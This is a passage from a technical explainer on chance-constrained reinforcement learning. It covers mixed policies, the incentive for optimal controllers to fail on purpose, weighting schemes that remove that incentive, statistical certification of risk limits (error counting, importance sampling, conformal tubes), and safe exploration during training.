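| medium maze | 1,136 | 0.10 | 93.2 | 0.649 | 281.7 | 0.001 |
| large maze | 6,553,600 | 0.10 | timed out | timed out | 1,311 | 0.062 |
| wealth | 50 | 0.05 | 17.8 | 0.234 | 23.3 | 0.035 |

RAlph stayed within the limit in all four tasks, so the optimistic assumption did no visible harm. RAMCP exceeded the limit in two of them because it was too slow to find a good plan in the time allowed. With five times as many simulations per move, its risk in the medium maze was still 0.411.

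RAlph did not always find the best policy. In the large maze, it earned 1,311 with the limit of 0.10 and 1,276 without a limit. Removing a constraint can't lower the best achievable return, so the search without a limit must have missed a better policy. Brázdil and colleagues observed that a strict limit keeps the search to a smaller part of the state space, which can help when the risky paths aren't worth taking.

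One small maze had a trap next to the direct path to the gold, and the robot could be pushed sideways when it moved forward, so it couldn't take that path at ω = 0. After some tuning, RAlph found the only safe solution, driving in circles until a random push moved the robot past the danger.

### The objection to mixed policies

In the three-route example, the best policy for ω = 0.05 chooses the short route with probability 4/9 and the long route otherwise. On short-route days, the owner knowingly sends the vehicle out at a risk of 0.10, twice the permitted level. One could object that this breaks the limit.

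The reply is that a policy's random draw is no different from other chance events in the run. If fog determined which route was open, a deterministic policy would also send the vehicle down the short route on some days. Forbidding random draws therefore doesn't keep the current risk below ω. To do that, the owner would have to apply the limit in every state the policy can reach.

The draw also doesn't have to be unfair to the people who live along the routes. Before the draw, someone on the short route faces a 4/9 · 0.10 = 0.044 chance of an accident there per run, and someone on the long route faces a 0.006 chance, both below 0.05.

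This reply is convincing for a fleet that makes the same trip every day, but weaker for a single trip with a passenger on board. Nobody can undo the fog, but the owner can see the result of the draw and still choose another route. Schmid and colleagues, whose method produces mixed policies, concluded in 2023 that the problem covers safety and cost only on average over endless repetitions from the same starting state. They considered it suitable for processes that return to this state after each run.

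An owner who doesn't intend to accept the result of the draw should rule out mixed policies from the start. If the vehicle draws again whenever the short route comes up, it always ends up on the long route and earns 6, while the middle route would have earned 7 without a draw.

### When a failed run is cheap

A deliberate failure counts the same towards ρ as an accident. If failing saves money, an agent that maximises expected return has a reason to fail on purpose until it has used up the permitted risk. Schmid and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and compared it with learning agents that break a rule for a short-term reward. Those agents stop doing so with enough training, but longer training doesn't help here because even the optimal policy may fail deliberately.

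Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example with a single decision, in which the agent minimises cost.

| Action | Cost | Probability of staying safe | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| give up | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| try | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The owner requires the run to be safe with probability at least 0.25, so ω = 0.75. An agent that always tries is safe in 50% of runs at a cost of 1. An agent that tries in half of its runs and gives up in the rest is safe in 25% of runs at an average cost of 0.5. The second policy is the only optimal one. It makes the agent fail on purpose in half of all runs, although half of these would have been safe if the agent had tried.

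The 2023 paper gives a more realistic example, in which a fishery tries to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units throughout with a probability of at least 75%. Below this level, the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. Under the optimal policy, the fishery takes whatever is left once the stock is in serious danger. Under the older method, which penalizes every unsafe step, the fishery avoids a collapse until near the end and then causes one on purpose. The optimal policy catches 130.13 units on average and the older method 121.69, both with a 75% chance of preserving the stock.

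In another simulation, a vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with a probability of 90%. With the older method, a vehicle that strayed into the area left it as fast as possible. Under the optimal policy, it carried on through the area, because after the first violation only the cost still mattered. This lowered the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260.

Such behaviour can be acceptable when the error is harmless and reversible. The 2026 paper mentions a building that warms to 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer. If the owner accepts this on some days, it makes sense to choose the days when cooling costs most. But an airline would not want to count the fuel saved by a crash as a benefit.

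### Counting only the cost of successful runs

Schmid and colleagues (2026) address this by leaving the cost of failed runs out of the objective. In the simplest version, which counts only the cost of safe runs, an agent that is accumulating a high cost could fail on purpose to remove that cost from the total.

They therefore give each finished run a weight a between 0 and 1 and solve

minimise E[a · cost], subject to E[a · safe] ≥ 1 − ω,

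where "safe" is 1 for a run without an error and 0 otherwise. The solver chooses the weights together with the policy. A failed run gets a weight of 0, because it would add cost without helping to meet the constraint. A safe run also gets a weight of 0 if its cost is above a certain cut-off, which depends on the Lagrange multiplier. Crashing an expensive run then brings no advantage, since the run no longer counts either way. The actual probability of a safe run is still at least 1 − ω, because the weighted figure can only understate it.

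The weight depends on the total cost of the run, so the agent has to keep track of the cost so far. Schmid and colleagues add this running total to the state, alongside the record of whether an error has occurred. At the end of the run, the agent also decides whether to count it. With these additions, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP again, and they solve it with a multiplier and a mixture of policies as before.

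#### The delivery robot

In the test, a simulated robot has 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles, using as little drive power as possible. Failing to arrive counts as an error, and the robot must succeed with a probability of at least 60%, so ω = 0.4. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under the new policy, it always set off and took a shorter route close to the obstacles, where it failed only by accident. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average cost of a successful delivery was 21.8 with the standard policy and 19.7 with the new one.

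They also tested both policies on four other obstacle layouts.

| Layout | Successful runs: standard | Successful runs: new | Failed runs: standard | Failed runs: new | All runs: standard | All runs: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
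| balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

The difference is clearest in the cost of failed runs, which was below 1 under the standard policy, so the robot had barely moved. The new policy reduced the cost of successful runs by between 1% and 24%. The comparison is slightly rough because the averages in the table imply success rates that range from about 56% to 62%.

In the layout with the slit, Schmid and colleagues also varied the required success rate. With the standard policy, lowering it did not reduce the cost of successful runs, because the robot stayed at the start more often. With the new policy, lowering the success rate from 96% to 64% reduced the cost of a successful run from 16.99 to 14.61, because the robot could take the shortcut through the slit.

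#### Drawbacks

If the owner also pays for failed runs, the new policy costs more on average than the standard policy, by up to 27% in the table. An owner who pays for electricity whether or not the parcel arrives may therefore prefer the standard policy, as long as a failed delivery does no harm.

High-cost safe runs are another weak point. When a run's cost is above the cut-off, neither that cost nor the run's safety affects the objective or the constraint, so the agent has no incentive to crash or to avoid crashing.

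For the same reason, several policies can be equally good. In the one-step example, an agent that always tries can count half of its safe runs, which gives a weighted cost of 0.25. An agent that tries half of the time and counts every safe run also gets 0.25. The remedy therefore permits the policy that is safe in 50% of runs, but also the one that is safe in 25%. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies, but as written it maximises only the safety of the runs that count, which is 25% for both policies. Maximising the safety of all runs would break the tie. In their tests with more time steps, Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity of this kind.

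Tracking the running total also makes the computation larger. For the robot, the model grew from 2,500 grid cells to 562,500 combinations of cell and cost, and solving it for a single multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds. A reinforcement learning version needed no grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes, and its successful routes had higher costs in three of the four layouts.

A simpler option is to keep the risk limit and also penalize each failure. If the penalty is f in the one-step example, giving up has a cost of f and trying has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5f, so the agent always tries once f is above 2. But someone then has to choose f, with all the difficulties of choosing a penalty.

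### Whether the feed tank has the same incentive

Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank problem seems to give a controller a reason to fail on purpose. An error ends the run with a value of 0, the best result the remaining steps could bring, so a controller that lets the tank overflow avoids the penalty for every later deviation from the ideal outflow.

Geibel and Wysotzki chose the value 0 because the constraint counts only the first violation, so the controller is free to release the ideal amount afterwards. This value is correct for their problem. The incentive to fail on purpose would remain even if the run continued after an error, because it comes from combining such a constraint with a reward that ignores the tank level.

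Suppose the tank level is 0.72 before the last step and the expected inflow is 1.2. With the ideal outflow of 0.8, the level rises to about 0.76 and the tank almost certainly exceeds its limit of 0.75. Releasing 1.0 would keep the level near 0.74 but add a squared deviation of 0.04, twice the average for a whole run under the learned controller at ω = 0.1. If the weight ξ on the return is above about 24, the controller scores better by letting the tank overflow.

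A controller that observes the level can thus save its permitted errors for the runs in which avoiding an error would require the most deviation. A fixed list of outflows can't do this, because it is the same in every run. Geibel and Wysotzki don't report whether their controllers behaved this way, and it can't be determined from their averages of risk and deviation. Early termination may also explain part of the learned list's surprising lead over Li and colleagues' plan at ω = 0.2, because if the test runs stopped at the first error, any later deviations counted as zero.

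In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, the agent instead has an incentive to avoid errors, because an error ends any chance of a reward, which they describe as an implicit punishment. The toy plant is similar, since an explosion ends production. A designer can check for an incentive to fail by comparing the return after an error with the return the agent could still get by staying safe. If the return after an error is higher in some state, the agent has a reason to fail there, and only the limit on ρ restrains it.

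## Checking that a policy keeps to its risk limit

Before relying on a risk limit, the owner needs evidence that the finished policy meets it. The agent's risk estimates from training aren't enough, because they may be out of date or wrong. An engineer can run the policy many times and count the runs that enter an error state, or compute its risk from a model.

### Counting errors in test runs

If k of n independent test runs enter an error state, the estimated risk is k/n. The standard error, √(ρ(1 − ρ)/n), measures how far the estimate typically lies from the true risk ρ. Geibel and Wysotzki tested each feed-tank policy on 1,000 runs. At a risk of 0.10, this gives a standard error of 0.0095, which is too few runs to reliably distinguish a risk of 0.10 from one of 0.11.

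If no run contains an error, this formula gives a standard error of 0, as if the policy were certainly safe. An exact upper bound, the largest risk at which k or fewer errors would still occur with a probability of at least 5%, avoids this problem. A policy with risk ρ completes n runs without an error with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the bound when no errors are observed, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

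| Errors in 1,000 runs | Estimated risk | Standard error from the estimate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0047 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0031 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0095 | 0.117 |

"95% confidence" means that the bound falls below the true risk in at most 5% of such tests. To show that a policy meets ω = 0.10, an engineer with 1,000 runs can accept at most 84 errors.

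A limit of 0.0001 requires about 30,000 runs without an error. A policy with half the permitted risk has only a 22% chance of passing this test. If the engineer allows up to two errors, the test needs about 63,000 runs, and the same policy passes 39% of the time. The engineer has to fix the number of runs and permitted errors in advance, because adding runs until the policy passes gives a bad policy extra chances to pass.

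The test runs must also be as long as the real ones, because the risk grows with the length of the run.

A test with randomly drawn starting states measures the average risk over those states. If the limit applies to every starting state, each one needs its own test. Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world has 25 starting squares and a risk limit of ω = 0.13. For 95% confidence in all 25 results together, an engineer can allow each test a 0.2% chance of being wrong. Each square then needs 45 runs without an error, compared with 22 if only one square is tested.

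### Choosing among many policies

Suppose an engineer has trained 20 policies, each with a true risk of 0.10, and tests each in 1,000 runs. The lowest of the 20 risk estimates will be about 0.082 on average. The policy with this estimate is no safer than the others, because fewer of its test runs reached an error state only by chance.

This can lead the engineer to approve a policy that breaks the limit. If all 20 policies have a risk of 0.11 and the limit is 0.10, there is about a 17% chance for each policy that its estimated risk falls within the limit. The chance that at least one appears to meet the limit is more than 97%.

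Geibel and Wysotzki's rule is to choose the highest-value policy whose estimated risk is within the limit. This tends to select policies near the limit, including some whose true risk exceeds it but was underestimated. The engineer should therefore test the chosen policy in fresh runs rather than rely on the runs used to choose it.

If fresh runs are impractical, the engineer can tighten the first test. Allowing each of the 20 policies a 0.25% chance of a wrong bound keeps the chance that any bound is wrong to at most 5%. The bound after n runs with no errors then rises from about 3/n to about 6/n. The engineer needs the same correction if the chosen policy fails its fresh test and the engineer tests another, because each additional test is another chance to approve a bad policy.

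### Errors too rare to count

Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million runs without an error. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) describes importance sampling, the usual way to reduce the number of runs needed. The simulator makes errors more common, and the engineer corrects for this by giving each run a weight equal to the run's probability under the original conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the runs with an error, divided by the total number of runs.

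Suppose an error occurs only if three valves all fail in the same run, each independently with probability 0.01. The risk is 0.01³, or one in a million. The engineer raises each valve's failure probability to 0.5 in the simulator, so on average one run in eight contains an error. Each of these runs has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, so the expected estimate of the risk is 0.000008/8, which is again one in a million. With 1,000 altered runs, the standard error is about 8% of the risk. Ordinary simulation would need about 143 million runs for the same precision.

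The method can badly underestimate the risk if the engineer overlooks a way for errors to happen. Suppose a software fault also causes an error, with probability 0.00001, and the altered simulator leaves this probability unchanged. The 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include the fault. The estimate then stays near one in a million, with a small standard error, although the true risk is 11 times as high.

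*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents a method for certifying a control system's failure probability with high confidence. The method searches for conditions that tend to cause failure, samples them more often, and weights the runs to correct for this. It also mixes the sampling distributions so that the weights stay bounded. For example, if half of the runs are drawn from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 2. The exact bound for counted errors doesn't apply to these weighted runs.

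Importance splitting copies promising runs without changing the probabilities. For a tank that rarely overflows, the engineer could set several levels below the rim and start new runs from those that reach each level. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, six stages give a risk of one in a million. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that some automatic ways of choosing them don't work when the rare event depends on unusual timing. A repair that takes far too long might be an example.

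Sometimes the danger comes from the agent's own random choices. Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimate such risks in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) by changing the agent's model so that dangerous outputs become more common. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and compared the results with independent estimates.

### Guarantees from a model

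If the transition probabilities are known, the risk recursion gives a policy's exact risk without any test runs. The result is only as accurate as those probabilities, and small errors in them add up over a long run. If the modelled chance of entering an error state is 0.00005 per step and the true chance is 0.0001, the calculated risk over 1,000 steps is 0.049, while the true risk is 0.095.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, don't assume a known model. Their method, ReCORS, learns to predict the system's next state and measures how wrong the predictions can be. It then checks whether the policy stays safe despite this uncertainty. For a finished deterministic policy and a fixed number of steps, the check works as follows:

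1. Use the learned predictor to forecast the states that follow each starting state.
2. Compare forecasts with 1,000 real runs to set a margin of error for each step. The margins should be wide enough that a new run stays within all of them with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. In one version, 100 runs determine how to weight the steps. The other 900 are ranked by their largest weighted forecast error, and the 811th smallest sets the margins.
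3. Draw 2,000 new starting states. For each, surround the forecast with its margins and check whether the resulting tube of possible states touches an error state.
4. Combine the share v of tubes that touch no error state with an allowance for the limited number n of starting states.

The bound is

1 − ρ ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where δ, here 0.05, allows for an unrepresentative sample of starts. Even if all 2,000 tubes are clear, the right side is only 0.97 · 0.90 · 0.95 = 0.83. At these settings the method can't show that a policy's risk is below 0.17. A limit of 0.05 would be within reach with α = 0.02, δ = 0.01 and about 6,100 clear tubes, but a smaller α makes the tubes wider and more likely to touch an error state.

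The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds from each starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the margins, guarantees it only on average over starting states. The margins could therefore hold in every run from the easiest 90% of starting states and fail in every run from the other 10%. An engineer can avoid this assumption by adding up the chances that a tube touches an error state (0.03), that a run leaves its tube (0.10) and that the sample of starting states is unrepresentative (0.05). This gives a risk of at most 0.18, which is only a slightly weaker bound than the theorem's.

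The other assumptions are mild for a system with unknown dynamics. The starts must be independent draws from the distribution the owner cares about, and the calibration data must be separate from them. Ma and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the full state, and they describe this assumption as an important open problem.

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other learning methods in seven simulated settings, including driving, drone flight and balancing a pole on a cart. On the pole task, no other method gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while the ReCORS policy still had a high guaranteed probability of safety after 50 steps (2.5 seconds). Two of the other methods matched ReCORS on drone tasks, but only because their drones hardly moved. For longer runs, they report the share of time steps with a violation, which is low for ReCORS but doesn't give the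 probability that a run contains one.

Counting errors certifies a finished policy more strongly than the tubes do. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs contained an error, that would be enough to show that ρ is at most 0.003. The tubes are more useful during training, when they give the agent a measure of how close its policy comes to an error state before an error happens. ReCORS uses this measure, along with the reward and the width of the margins, and gradually extends the number of steps over which the policy is meant to stay safe.

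### When deployment differs from testing

All these bounds apply only to the conditions of the test. In a simulation by García and Fernández, a car learned to park without collisions while random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected its steering. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.3, the car kept colliding with the wall, even though it was no longer trying out new actions. With still more noise, it crashed in every run.

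An engineer can sometimes calculate an upper bound on the overall risk even when the tests don't cover all conditions. Suppose tests show a risk of at most 0.003, but 2% of real runs take place in conditions that the tests didn't cover. In the worst case, all of those runs enter an error state, so the overall risk could be as high as 0.98 · 0.003 + 0.02 ≈ 0.023. This calculation is of little use if nobody knows how often the untested conditions occur.

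The owner should also keep counting errors after deployment. If the risk is 0.003 or less, the chance of three or more errors in the first 100 runs is below 0.4%, so three errors would be good reason to stop and look for a change in conditions. With real equipment, though, this check can only detect a problem after the errors have caused damage.

### Errors made while learning

An agent may make many errors during training even if its final policy is safe. The expected number of errors is the sum, over all training runs, of the risk of the policy used in each run. With an average risk of 0.05 over 10,000 runs, the agent makes about 500 errors.

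Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm limits only the risk of the final policy. It needs errors to learn from, because an agent that never enters an error state can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones. García and Fernández observed this when they adapted the algorithm to their own tasks. It needed about 3,000 runs to learn the risks of flying a simulated helicopter and about 6,000 to learn those of balancing a pole. In a business simulation, the agent went bankrupt too rarely to learn the risk of bankruptcy at all.

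#### Known and unknown states

García and Fernández therefore rely on the measure of unfamiliarity described earlier. They call a state *known* if it is close enough to one in the agent's memory and *unknown* otherwise, and they assume that all error states are initially unknown.

The PI-SRL algorithm also needs a teacher, an existing controller that is safe but performs poorly. In the first of two learning stages, the agent copies the teacher. In a known state it repeats the action stored with the nearest remembered state, and in an unknown state it lets the teacher act and stores the result. In the parking task, the agent hardly needed the teacher after 40 to 50 runs, and it had no collisions in this stage.

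In the second stage, the agent adds small random changes to its remembered actions. If these take it into an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The agent learns only from runs with a return close to the best so far, and it replaces an old action only if the new one turned out better than expected. The user starts with tiny changes and makes them larger until the policy is good enough or too many accidents happen.

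In the parking task, very small changes caused no collisions but barely improved on the teacher. Larger changes gave the highest total return but caused an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 runs, or about one run in six. Still larger changes led to more collisions and a lower return. The helicopter had no crashes at a medium setting, but its total return was −180 million, compared with −76 million at a higher setting that did cause crashes.

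PI-SRL had fewer failures than Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, with comparable or better returns. But it sets no limit on the probability of an error, and the teacher may be unable to save an agent that is already in danger. García and Fernández considered some accidents inevitable if the agent was to outperform its teacher.

#### Guarantees during training

Recent methods try to guarantee safety throughout training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the system and tracks the model's uncertainty. Before each action, it adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

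The agent can try out dangerous behaviour in its learned model. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. The agent therefore looks for better behaviour that doesn't trigger a takeover.

Wendl and colleagues state a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every training run uses a policy whose expected discounted cost is within the budget. The theorem requires normally distributed noise, sufficiently smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model and a cautious policy that is already safe. Their method, SOOPER, did better than the comparison methods on both safety and return in two sets of benchmark tasks. They also tested it on real hardware.

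However, when outcomes are random, the rule seems to have the same weakness as replanning with a fresh limit. Suppose the budget is 0.05, the cautious policy has no risk, and a gamble has a 0.04 probability of causing an error with a cost of 1. Once the model is accurate, the rule allows the gamble. If no error occurs, the agent has used none of its budget, so the rule allows the gamble again. With γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps gambling until its first error has an expected discounted cost of about 0.8. The assumptions don't obviously exclude this case, so the theorem may need a stricter rule or a further condition.

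A guarantee of safety during training also depends on how many policies it has to cover. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) guarantees with probability at least 1 − Tδ that every policy tried in T rounds of learning meets its constraints. To keep the overall chance of failure to 5% over 1,000 rounds, δ has to be 0.00005. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees zero constraint violation only after an initial estimation phase, during which bounded violations can occur.

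A policy with zero constraint violation can still enter an error state, because the constraint ρ ≤ 0.05 allows a risk of 0.05. To keep the expected number of errors in 10,000 training runs below one, every policy used in training would need a risk below 0.0001. Testing whether one policy meets that limit would take 30,000 runs, three times as many as the training.
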